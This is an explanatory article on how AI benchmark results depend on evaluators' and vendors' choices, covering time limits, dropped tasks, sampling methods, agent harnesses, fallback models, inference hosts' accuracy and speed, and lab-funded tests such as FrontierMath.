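A benchmark with a time limit also needs a rule for unfinished work. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and 78 of the runs by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash hit that limit. The graders graded whatever code existed at the deadline, and 65 of the 78 runs passed. If they had failed every run that hit the limit, Gemini would have lost about ten points and fallen from seventh place to last of eleven, unless the rule had also lowered its rivals' scores substantially. Some leaderboards remove this discretion.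 Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, requires five trials per task and forbids entrants to change the time or memory limits, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

Evaluators can also raise a model's score by dropping tasks. If a model solves 70 out of 100 tasks and the evaluator drops ten that it failed, the score becomes 70 out of 90, or 78%. Dropping broken tasks is legitimate, but the reason has to be independent of how the favoured model did on them. Some services also use a fallback, where a second model answers if the first one refuses, so a score published under the first model's name partly includes the second model's answers.

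### Gemini, Grok 3 and the 23 missing tasks

In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini, 89.8% for the experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's score came from a "5-shot" test, in which the prompt contains five example questions with answers. Gemini's came from CoT@32, in which the model answers each question 32 times, reasoning step by step each time.

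Gemini scored 83.7% on the 5-shot test, according to figures patrickvonplaten listed in *Gemini vs. GPT4*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That is below both GPT-4 and the human experts, so Google's two headline claims depended on the 32-sample method (CoT@32). The claim to have beaten GPT-4 was still partly right, since Gemini did better when both models used CoT@32, though it did worse when both used the 5-shot prompt, according to The Decoder.

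Google disclosed in a footnote that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques", and its technical report, *Gemini*, gave results for both methods. But the report's abstract repeats the claim about human experts without mentioning the method. A reader who compared only the numbers in large type on the website would have got the 5-shot ranking backwards.

In February 2025 xAI made a similar comparison using a majority vote. It reported scores of 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts ("cons@64"). Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) reports that an OpenAI employee objected to xAI comparing these scores with 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. On a single attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini 82%, both below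 o3-mini-high's score.

Voting also reversed the order of xAI's own models. Grok 3 mini led Grok 3 by 4.7 points on one attempt but trailed it by 2.5 with voting over 64. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score and about 9 to Grok 3 mini's, so adding a fixed bonus to o3-mini-high's 86.6% would not reliably estimate its score with voting. The margins were also small. An AIME paper has 15 questions, so xAI's advertised lead of 6.7 points amounts to one question, or two if both of the year's papers count.

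Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. In an article that Kowatek reposted, TechCrunch points out that those charts compared OpenAI's models with one another. Babuschkin's reply may show that OpenAI was inconsistent, but it doesn't make the Grok 3 chart a fair comparison. xAI still advertised Grok 3 as the "world's smartest AI".

OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but it had left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that did not run reliably on its machines. A score of 74.9% on the other 477 means about 357 successes. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would have been about 71%, and if it had solved them all, about 76%. The omission could therefore have raised the score by as much as 3.5 points or lowered it by about one. OpenAI later stopped using the benchmark because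 of flaws it described in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

There is little sign that OpenAI chose the tasks to suit GPT-5. It published a list of the 23 tasks it left out and applied the same rule to the older models in its table. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, describes such exclusions as fairly common among AI developers. Epoch AI itself left out 16 tasks for similar reasons. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the problem and used all 500 for later models. But a buyer who compares scores from two labs may be comparing results on different sets of tasks, and a lead of one or two points could disappear on the full set.

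OpenAI made another defensible change in the same announcement. On MultiChallenge, Scale AI's test of instruction-following, it replaced the usual LLM judge, GPT-4o, with o3-mini because GPT-4o often marked answers wrongly. This improved the grading, but GPT-5's score of 69.6% isn't comparable with scores from the old judge.

### The same model in different harnesses

Companies now sell harnesses as products. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex give a model tools for reading and editing files, a long set of instructions and a way to shorten the conversation when it gets too long. Vendors claim that this engineering raises scores. Liu and Han report that Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab, advertises a 2.4-point gain for its own harness over Claude Code with the same model.

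A gain of that size could easily be luck. Liu and Han, who work at Shandong University, cite an experiment in which scores from ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of running the same test again. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source rival) and mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is a command line.

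On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of the outcomes from pass to fail or the reverse. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. No harness led consistently, and the three harnesses' average scores across the seven models were within 1.5 points of one another.

Two other 2026 studies also tested the same models in different harnesses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev, who work for the AI company Sentient Labs, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench. Dan and colleagues, who work for Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI, ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on their revised version of SWE-Bench Pro.

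| Study | Model | Tasks | Gap between best and worst harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50 | 2 points |
| Vats and Golev | MiniMax M2.5 | 50 | 8 points |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 642 | 0.9 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 642 | 1.7 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | 642 | 7.5 points |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 | 2.0 points |
| Liu and Han | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 445 | 1.8 points |
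| Liu and Han | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 445 | 4.7 points |
| Liu and Han | Qwen3.8-27B | 445 | 9.2 points |

The choice of harness typically changes a model's score by a few points, and occasionally by 7 to 9, but the best harness differs between models. OpenCode was the worst of the three harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Of the 34 runs that ended this way, 33 failed. On the 45 hard tasks, however, OpenCode was the best harness for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 tasks on both runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator who wanted to favour DeepSeek over Qwen could choose OpenCode and truthfully describe it as a popular harness that treats every model the same.

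Small gaps between harnesses can still change a ranking when scores are close. In Dan and colleagues' main table, Inkling scored 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and came tenth of eleven. In Pi, another open-source harness, it scored 84.1%, which would have put it last. Kimi K3 came third with 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent, but its 96.0% in Pi would have placed it behind GPT-6-Astra.

Some published gaps are much larger, though Liu and Han give a good reason to distrust them. In one study, five harnesses running the same model spread over 27.4 points, but one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A gap like that reflects how carefully the researchers installed the harness more than how good the harness is. Even capable testers have such problems. Dan and colleagues could not install two harnesses on some tasks until they patched the test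 environment, and they lost 13 runs because the harness and the grader used different versions of the same software.

Harnesses differ more in cost than in success. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness, but their success rates differed by at most 8 points. In Liu and Han's experiments, the most expensive harness cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to four times as much, depending on the model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a separate experiment, HarnessTax, which paired seven models with three harnesses. The choice of harness again affected cost much more than success. If a leaderboard ranks by success alone, a vendor can therefore use much more computing to gain a slightly higher place without the extra cost showing in the ranking.

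### Does a lab's own harness help its own models?

A lab could tune its harness to its models, or train its models inside its harness, so one would expect its models to do better there than in other harnesses. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested this on 80 private programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of them in Anthropic's own harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a harness that works with models from many companies. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Compared with deepagents, the lab's own harness was 1.25 points worse for Opus (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and 1.25 points better for GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to +6.9). The experiment found no advantage but could easily have missed a difference of several points in the labs' favour.

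Arjmandi works for evolutionID, a German company that supplied the code behind most of the tasks and ran the tests on its own agent platform. Because the platform supports several harnesses, the company has some interest in finding that customers can switch between them. The result is also limited because the 80 tasks don't represent ordinary work. Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two labs' own systems had disagreed in an earlier round.

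The average for Opus may hide two real and opposite effects. Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points on 61 tasks from company software and led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest problems. A contrast this large would rarely occur by chance, but Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and 19 problems is a small group. If the pattern holds, an evaluator could make Anthropic's harness look better or worse by changing the mix of tasks.

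The time limit mattered even more. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded the code written so far. Opus hit the limit in 32 of 160 runs in deepagents, and 11 of those runs passed. In Anthropic's harness it hit the limit only once, and that run failed. An early version of the protocol had counted every timeout as a failure. Under that rule, Opus would have passed 69 of 160 runs (43%) in deepagents and 78 of 159 (49%) in Anthropic's harness, an advantage of about 6 points for Anthropic's harness.

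Liu and Han ran a second test with Claude Opus 5.5, which connects to all three of their harnesses in the way Anthropic intends. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points (likely range 0 to 4), but the lead was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also ran a DeepSeek model in DeepSeek's own harness, where it solved 21 of the 45 tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the three other harnesses.

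The best available evidence suggests that any home advantage is usually small, but it could still decide first place. In the ranking by Dan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.3 points and Kimi K3 by 1.9, and both Claude models ran in Claude Code while Kimi K3 did not. There is also little evidence on models trained on records of one particular harness. Liu and Han cite research in which such models lost as much as 29 points when they moved to a different one.

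### One harness for everybody?

The simplest way to compare models is to run them all in the same harness. SWE-bench does this in a separate "Bash Only" ranking, because its main leaderboard compares whole systems. *Position* (2026), a paper on the faults of coding benchmarks, argues that a score reported with only the model's name is uninformative, and that leaderboards should require entrants to state the harness and its version. It cites reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified differed by 4 to 10 points between standard and custom harnesses. These differences are larger than the controlled experiments usually found, perhaps because developers publicise custom harnesses that work.

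A common harness gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions suit some models better than others. mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten long conversations, so a run ends when the conversation exceeds the model's context window. In one of Liu and Han's tests, this stopped 11 of 45 runs by Qwen3.8-27B, whereas the same problem stopped at most one run each in Claude Code and OpenCode. The model also failed most of those 11 tasks in the other harnesses, so the stopped runs lowered its score only slightly. A model with a larger context window would not have had this problem.

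A common harness may also measure something that nobody buys. A company that subscribes to Claude Code gets Anthropic's models with Anthropic's tools, and a test in mini-SWE-agent doesn't tell it how well that product works. Each maker's best harness answers the buyer's question more directly. It also gives the maker a chance to try several harnesses and report the best result. Suppose a lab tries three equally good ones, and luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what the repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified showed. The best of the three will on average be about 1.3 points too high. (The same thing happens when companies choose among private variants of a model.)

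Whether model makers or the leaderboard's publisher choose the harness and settings, someone with a stake in the result controls them. Makers can each optimise for their own model, and the publisher can pick a common harness that suits a favoured model or customer. Publishing results from both the maker's harness and a common one would limit the damage, because readers could see when a model leads only in its maker's harness. Artificial Analysis already uses both kinds of harness, for different purposes. In July 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5 on office work in Stirrup, its own open-source harness, and on programming in Anthropic's Claude Code. Its coding ranking gives each combination of model, harness and effort level a separate row.

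Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their makers' harnesses, and ran Gemini, the open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent. They label each row clearly and describe the results as scores for systems. But Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 ran in different harnesses, so a reader can't tell how much of the 6-point gap between them comes from the models.

Liu and Han recommend publishing a rerun beside every claimed difference between harnesses. This would require roughly one more round of testing and would show that many small leads are due to chance. In their first run on one set of 445 tasks, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference that a vendor could have published as a win if it had run only that test.

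### Ranking a service beside a single model

In June 2026 evaluators disagreed about how to score a product that sometimes passed questions to a different model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with filters for potentially harmful requests in fields such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, a flagged request went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Developers whose software used the model directly received a refusal and could choose to send the request to Opus.

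Users and testers could easily miss the switch between models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which had tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before its release, included the fallback answers in the model's score. It ranked Fable 5 first on its combined index with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, and disclosed that fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks. Anthropic had said fallback would affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be right, since benchmarks contain more advanced science questions than ordinary conversations do.

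Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. With fallback, the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and came second. With each refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score. But Fable 5's overall score across all of Vals AI's tests barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the effect depends heavily on the subject.

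On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% but fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of them. Opus 4.8 alone came next, more than 7 points behind. Counting the fallback questions as failures would cut Fable 5's score to 44%, behind Opus, if Opus had answered them all correctly. If Opus did about as well on them as on the rest, Fable 5 would lose about 4 points and stay ahead. Artificial Analysis's summary doesn't give enough information to tell which happened.

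Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports Fable 5's results with and without the tasks that fell back partly or wholly to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5. With the fallback tasks included, it passed 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5, so fallback slightly widened Fable 5's deficit on this test.

There is a reasonable case for counting fallback answers, because a customer who asks a flagged question gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which may be good. A test with the filters removed would measure a version that the public can't use. The Batch makes this point, but adds that Anthropic can retune the filters at any time, which could change the blended score.

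Scores are hard to compare when a ranking lists a service that uses a fallback model alongside an open-weight model. The open-weight model comes without a fallback, so its score reflects only its own answers. A company that downloads it could add a fallback, but the leaderboard doesn't test that combination. The service's blended score is a fair guide for choosing between services but a poor guide to which model is more capable. A vendor could also abuse the arrangement by sending the hardest questions to a stronger, more expensive model and taking credit for the answers under the cheaper model's name. Anthropic's fallback, by contrast, was weaker than its main model.

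Artificial Analysis kept its policy and made it more visible. When it ranked Fable 5.1 first in September 2026, it reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens, and its listings now include "Default Fallback" in the model's name. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, which sets the current rules for its coding ranking, distinguishes between kinds of refusal. If the company hosting a model blocks a request, Artificial Analysis tries again up to ten times before giving a zero. If the model itself refuses and ends the attempt, it gets a zero with no second try. If another model takes over, the finished work counts in full. A service with a fallback can thus earn points on a task where a single model that refused would get none. Artificial Analysis publishes how often each of these happens, and a blocked rate of 2% means refusals lowered a model's score by at most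 2 points.

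## Can the figures published by companies that host models be trusted?

A score for an open-weight model also depends on which company runs the model. Many inference providers, or hosts, sell access to the same models. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The slowest produced 248 tokens per second and the fastest 2,988. Scores for the same model on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition differed by up to 12.5 points.

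*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charged within 5% of the official price for popular models, although their speeds varied widely. When prices are similar, speed is an obvious thing to advertise, and some changes that make a model faster also make it less accurate.

### What a host can change

A host can store a model's billions of numbers in fewer bits each, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory they take up and usually speeds up the model, but it also rounds every number. *Token Arena* links the 12.5-point gap to "Turbo" services that use an 8-bit format. That may not fully explain the gap, because OpenAI released most of this model's numbers in a 4-bit format.

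The host's software also has to format each conversation the way conversations were formatted in the model's training. A chat template does this by adding markers that show who is speaking. If the marker that opens the model's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. To use a tool, a model writes a request as text, which the host's parser converts into a command. If the parser is too strict, it throws away usable requests.

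Hosts also limit the length of prompts and answers. They process many customers' requests in batches, and a larger batch lowers the cost of each request but usually slows it down. Batching can also change the order of the arithmetic slightly, which occasionally changes an answer. Aggregators such as OpenRouter pass each request to one of several hosts, so two identical requests may run under different settings unless the customer specifies the host.

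Customers can't see most of this, but they can compare outputs. In summer 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collected answers from 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models and compared them statistically with answers from Meta's published weights, run at commonly accepted levels of precision. Several services failed, most often those of Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity, and Perplexity's failed every time. Some differed from Meta's model more than an entirely different model would have. However, the test detects any difference in output, so a host could fail it without serving a worse model.

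### Two measures of speed

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the response. Output speed is the number of tokens per second, which some testers calculate using only the time after the first token arrives, while others include the wait.

Suppose a host takes 0.22 seconds to start and then produces 270 tokens per second. A 150-token answer takes 0.78 seconds including the wait, which works out to 193 tokens per second. For a 1,000-token answer, the speed including the wait is 255 tokens per second. Groq, which hosts models on chips it designs itself, had to explain a similar gap. It advertised more than 270 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B, but an outside test with 150-token answers measured 185.

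Artificial Analysis has used both definitions. Its output speed has included the wait since 3 November 2026, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. A host that advertises a figure from October now has an advantage over one that advertises a figure from December.

Four conditions of the test can change both measures:

- **Prompt length.** A host has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, so long prompts delay the first token. They can also slow down every later token, because the model has more text to refer back to.
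- **Load.** A busy host makes requests wait or puts them in larger batches. A host with few customers can look fast for that reason alone.
- **Region.** Requests take longer to reach a distant data centre. Artificial Analysis tests from one Google Cloud region in the central United States and acknowledges that this may favour some hosts.
- **Caching.** If a prompt begins with text the host has recently processed, the host can reuse the stored result. This saves time before the first token, and it also raises output speed if the clock starts with the request.

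The type of text also affects speed. Many hosts use speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them. Drafts of predictable text pass the check more often, so the text is generated faster.

A host can also choose which competitors it is compared with. Clarifai (2025) announced that Artificial Analysis had ranked its gpt-oss-120b service at the top, with 313 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis made the measurement, so the figure deserves more trust than one from Clarifai's own test. But Clarifai's *Top LLM inference providers compared*, which also uses Artificial Analysis's data, covers "GPU-based platforms". That category excludes hosts such as Cerebras and Groq, which use their own chips and compete mainly on speed.

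### Anyscale ranks its competitors

In 2023 Anyscale sold access to Llama models through a service called Anyscale Endpoints. That November it released LLMPerf, a free tool for measuring hosts' performance. Kadous, Huang and colleagues announced the tool in *Reproducible Performance Metrics for LLM Inference*, where they reported that Anyscale was 15% cheaper and 17% faster than its competitor Fireworks in typical use.

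A month later Anyscale turned the tool into a public leaderboard. The company sent each host 150 requests, five at a time, from a machine in Oregon. The prompts averaged 550 tokens and the answers 150. Anyscale's *Comparing LLM performance* (2023) explains that no standard workload existed, so the company modeled its test on the usage it had seen on its own service. This was a natural choice, but Anyscale's engineers had probably also tuned its system for that kind of workload.

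Objections came within two days. According to AI News' *Anyscale's Benchmark Criticisms* (2023), critics wanted Anyscale to show cost per token and to measure hosts over longer periods instead of in short bursts. Some argued that nobody should compare public services this way at all, because load, timing and batching affect the results too much. The head of Together, Vipul Ved Prakash, also disputed the leaderboard, which included his company.

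The objection about load was a good one, and Anyscale had conceded much of it in advance. It warned that its measurements depended on how busy each host was and where the test ran, and that some hosts might delay the first token to make the later ones arrive faster. In Anyscale's favour, it published its code and raw data, and a competitor could beat it on its own benchmark. Groq came first for output speed on Llama 2 70B, at 3 to 18 times the speed of the other hosts. Groq's headline used the 18-times figure, which compares it with the slowest host.

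The leaderboard seems to have lapsed before Anyscale fixed these problems. Anyscale had promised weekly updates, but SourcePulse's summary of the project, *llmperf-leaderboard*, dates the data to 19 December 2023 and lists the project as inactive. In February, Sanchez-Brizuela (2024), of the AI company Unify, criticised static tables such as Anyscale's. Artificial Analysis now meets several of the original objections by testing every six hours, sending requests concurrently and averaging the results over five days.

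### One model, eleven scores

Speed tests can't show whether a host has made a model worse. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis compared the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b at eleven hosts by running the AIME 2025 benchmark 32 times at each, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores and the update that followed.

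| Host | First results | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

Each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points, so Azure was four questions behind the leaders. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. That version ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and used the medium setting for every request. Microsoft fixed the fault, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. Until then, customers who chose a higher setting got less reasoning than they had asked for, though nothing suggests that Microsoft was trying to save money.

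CompactifAI's low score probably has a different cause, since the company sells compressed models. A press release that Willison found claimed that these models "retain original accuracy".

Small differences in the table mean little. Amazon's score fell by one question between the two dates, which could be chance. Durner cites results in which Amazon also trailed the leading host by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.9 on IFBench, a test of instruction-following. Amazon's shortfall therefore looks real, but the three tests don't identify a single most accurate host, because a different host led each one.

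### When the lab marks the hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model and also sells access to it. It therefore competes with every other company that hosts the model, and it gains customers if those companies look unreliable.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests how well hosts handle tools. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. Trigger similarity is an F-score for whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does at Moonshot. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that have the required format. These are some of the results for one version of Kimi K2 on 15 November 2025:

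| Service or software | Tool calls | Correctly formatted | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | baseline |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73.1% | at least 80% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 901 | 72.5% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
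| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

When Moonshot compares its own service with itself, trigger similarity averages only 84%, because the model's output is partly random. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80%. Groq and Nebius fell short of that, and Nebius made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot.

Baseten and Together may have had low schema scores because they were running standard software, rather than because they degraded the model to save money. Any host can use vLLM or SGLang, a similar open-source program, and both companies scored about the same as SGLang.

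vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces what went wrong with that software. In the first run, vLLM produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. Most of the failures occurred because vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn. vLLM also changed empty messages into a form the chat template couldn't handle, and its parser rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format. Once Moonshot had corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007.

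Another 318 calls still failed, and the main cause the post identifies is that the model called tools the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with the Enforcer, a component that limits the model's output to the tools on offer. vLLM had no equivalent. Moonshot's perfect score therefore depended on both the model and the Enforcer, and a host that ran the published model faithfully could still look defective. Moonshot advised hosts to add a similar safeguard, and several hosts did score 100%.

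Some of the test conversations had also favoured Moonshot AI. They contained badly formatted tool labels, which Moonshot says its own service had generated. That service repaired such labels before the model read them, but other hosts' software didn't, so the model could copy the mistake there. Moonshot corrected the labels in the published version of the test.

None of this shows that Moonshot set out to make its competitors look bad. It released the code and half of the test requests, and it helped fix vLLM. It also has a reason to want other hosts to do well, since a badly run copy harms the model's reputation. But Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) announces new results alongside a link to the company's paid service and a claim that the service gives "a major performance boost" in tool use.

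Buyers also can't assume that a host's score on one model applies to another. On the same day, DeepInfra scored 100% on the older Kimi model and 86.9% on Kimi K2 Thinking.

Moonshot has since expanded the test to cover images, mathematics and programming. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd scores users had reported were caused by wrong sampling settings, which control how random a model's output is. Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models so they can check their systems, and it plans a public leaderboard of the results. Outsiders can run the older tool test, but EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a third-party version, still uses Moonshot's responses as the standard.

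### A reference that no host supplies

Artificial Analysis runs the published weights itself so that it doesn't have to rely on the lab's service. Its Endpoint Accuracy Index, launched in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026), tests each host on tool use, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. The index divides the host's score on each test by the score of Artificial Analysis's own copy, then averages the three ratios.

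Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool use, compared with 37% for the reference copy, a year after the first comparison had drawn attention to differences between the model's hosts. On GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, the hosts with the tightest limits on answer length scored at most half the reference score on the academic questions, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

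The lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference. A host that cuts reasoning short can finish sooner, so it may look better on response time while giving worse answers.

The combined score can hide a serious fault. A host that gets 22% on tool use instead of 37%, and matches the reference on the other two tests, has an index of (59 + 100 + 100) / 3, or about 86%. Such a host may be fine for answering questions but useless for running an agent. A label such as "within range" also doesn't prove that a host is as good as the reference. Under Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, a host gets that label if the 95% interval around its score includes 100%, so a noisy result can pass more easily than a precise one. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis narrowed the intervals on the long-document test by raising the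 number of runs from 10 to 25.

### Can a host recognise a test?

A host that could identify test requests might send them to idle machines or answer them with a more precise copy of the model. Artificial Analysis forbids both. Its terms list ways a host might recognise its traffic, including by the account, internet address, content and timing of the requests. They also ban hosts from running test requests in smaller batches than ordinary ones. Artificial Analysis can remove a host that breaks the rules or expose it publicly. The terms don't describe any actual case of cheating.

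Some of the tests use accounts that hosts have provided for benchmarking, so those hosts know who is testing them. Artificial Analysis therefore also opens anonymous accounts, sends the same prompts from both kinds of account and investigates any differences in the results. This should catch a host that favours a known account, but not one that recognises the prompts, because both accounts would get the same special treatment. Drawing the prompts from a large and varied set makes them harder to recognise, but only Artificial Analysis can see how well this works.

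The November 2026 changes also gave hosts some influence over their measured speed. Artificial Analysis used to count output tokens with its own software and now generally uses the number each host reports. This includes reasoning that the host doesn't show to customers, but a host that overcounted would look faster. Artificial Analysis also has possible conflicts of its own, since its backers include Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which passes customers' requests to some of these hosts.

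SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, tests combinations of chips and serving software instead of commercial services. Its *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark that replays recorded agent sessions, including the pauses between requests, and raises the load by running more sessions at once. Anyone can retrieve the results without an account through the firm's *Public data API*. No host can give these tests special treatment, but they don't measure how a particular host's service performs at busy times.

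### Scoring the host along with the model

Stenstrom and colleagues, who disclose that their employer, Iterate.ai, sells AI systems, argue that a benchmark should name the host as part of what it tests. Their IB² protocol defines a tested system by eight things: the model, the host and route, the numerical precision, the reasoning effort, the limits on requests, the tools, the required output format and the harness. If any of them changes, the result belongs to a different system. They examined 18 earlier benchmarks and found that none of those measuring capability first checked whether the host could carry out the tasks. (MLPerf, an established benchmark of computing speed, does require a full description of the system.)

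IB² starts with ten checks that use made-up requests. They test, for instance, whether the host accepts enough images, the model can pick the right tool and answers can run long enough for the tasks. A host that fails gets no score, so its limits aren't counted against the model. After a host passes, its failures count against the system. The software that decides which failed requests to resend doesn't have access to the correct answers or the scores, so the evaluator can't retry only the tasks a favoured system got wrong. The first failure stays in the main score even if a second attempt works.

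The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B scored much worse at one of Iterate.ai's first two hosts than at the other. At a third host, which had passed all ten checks, it scored 68.27, about 6 points above the better of the first two results. This is weaker support for the protocol than it appears, because Iterate.ai completed the list of checks after the first two runs and so identified those hosts' limits on images and answer length only in hindsight.

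A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 77.38 in one set-up and 82.54 in another at the same precision. The interval around the 5.16-point difference runs from 0.11 to 10.60 and doesn't account for variation between repeated runs. Iterate.ai had also changed its harness between the two runs. Stenstrom and colleagues therefore don't attribute the difference to the host.

The checks also missed a problem. GLM-5.2, which Iterate.ai paired with a related model for images, passed all ten but came last with a score of 41.10. Its final answer broke the format rules in 24 cases, and 23 of those answers contained properly formatted data surrounded by ordinary prose. The authors acknowledge that a more forgiving parser would have recovered most of them. Iterate.ai's strictness lowered the score, much as vLLM's strict parser had lowered Kimi's.

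The test could reliably separate the eleven systems into only three groups: nine that scored between 68.27 and 88.34, one at 53.32, and GLM at 41.10. Stenstrom and colleagues also report finding no proven case of a published benchmark counting a host's limits against the model, although leaderboards seldom keep the records needed to show one.

The conclusion that buyers should judge whole systems also suits a company that sells systems. However, comparisons by Artificial Analysis independently support it, and they are much better evidence of how far hosts differ than IB²'s single runs. IB² also breaks its own rule once, because Iterate.ai did not name the third host, so readers can't tell where the 68.27 came from.

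## What happens when an AI lab funds or owns the test it is graded on?

A company that hosts someone else's model can change the model's score only through how it runs the model. An AI lab that funds or writes a test may also see the questions and answers before its competitors do, and it can choose when to announce a result and when to stop using the test. OpenAI has funded or written tests of its own models several times, and the best-documented cases involve one mathematics test and two coding tests.

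### FrontierMath and the o3 score

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI kept nearly all of them secret, so, the press reported, AI companies could not train on them.

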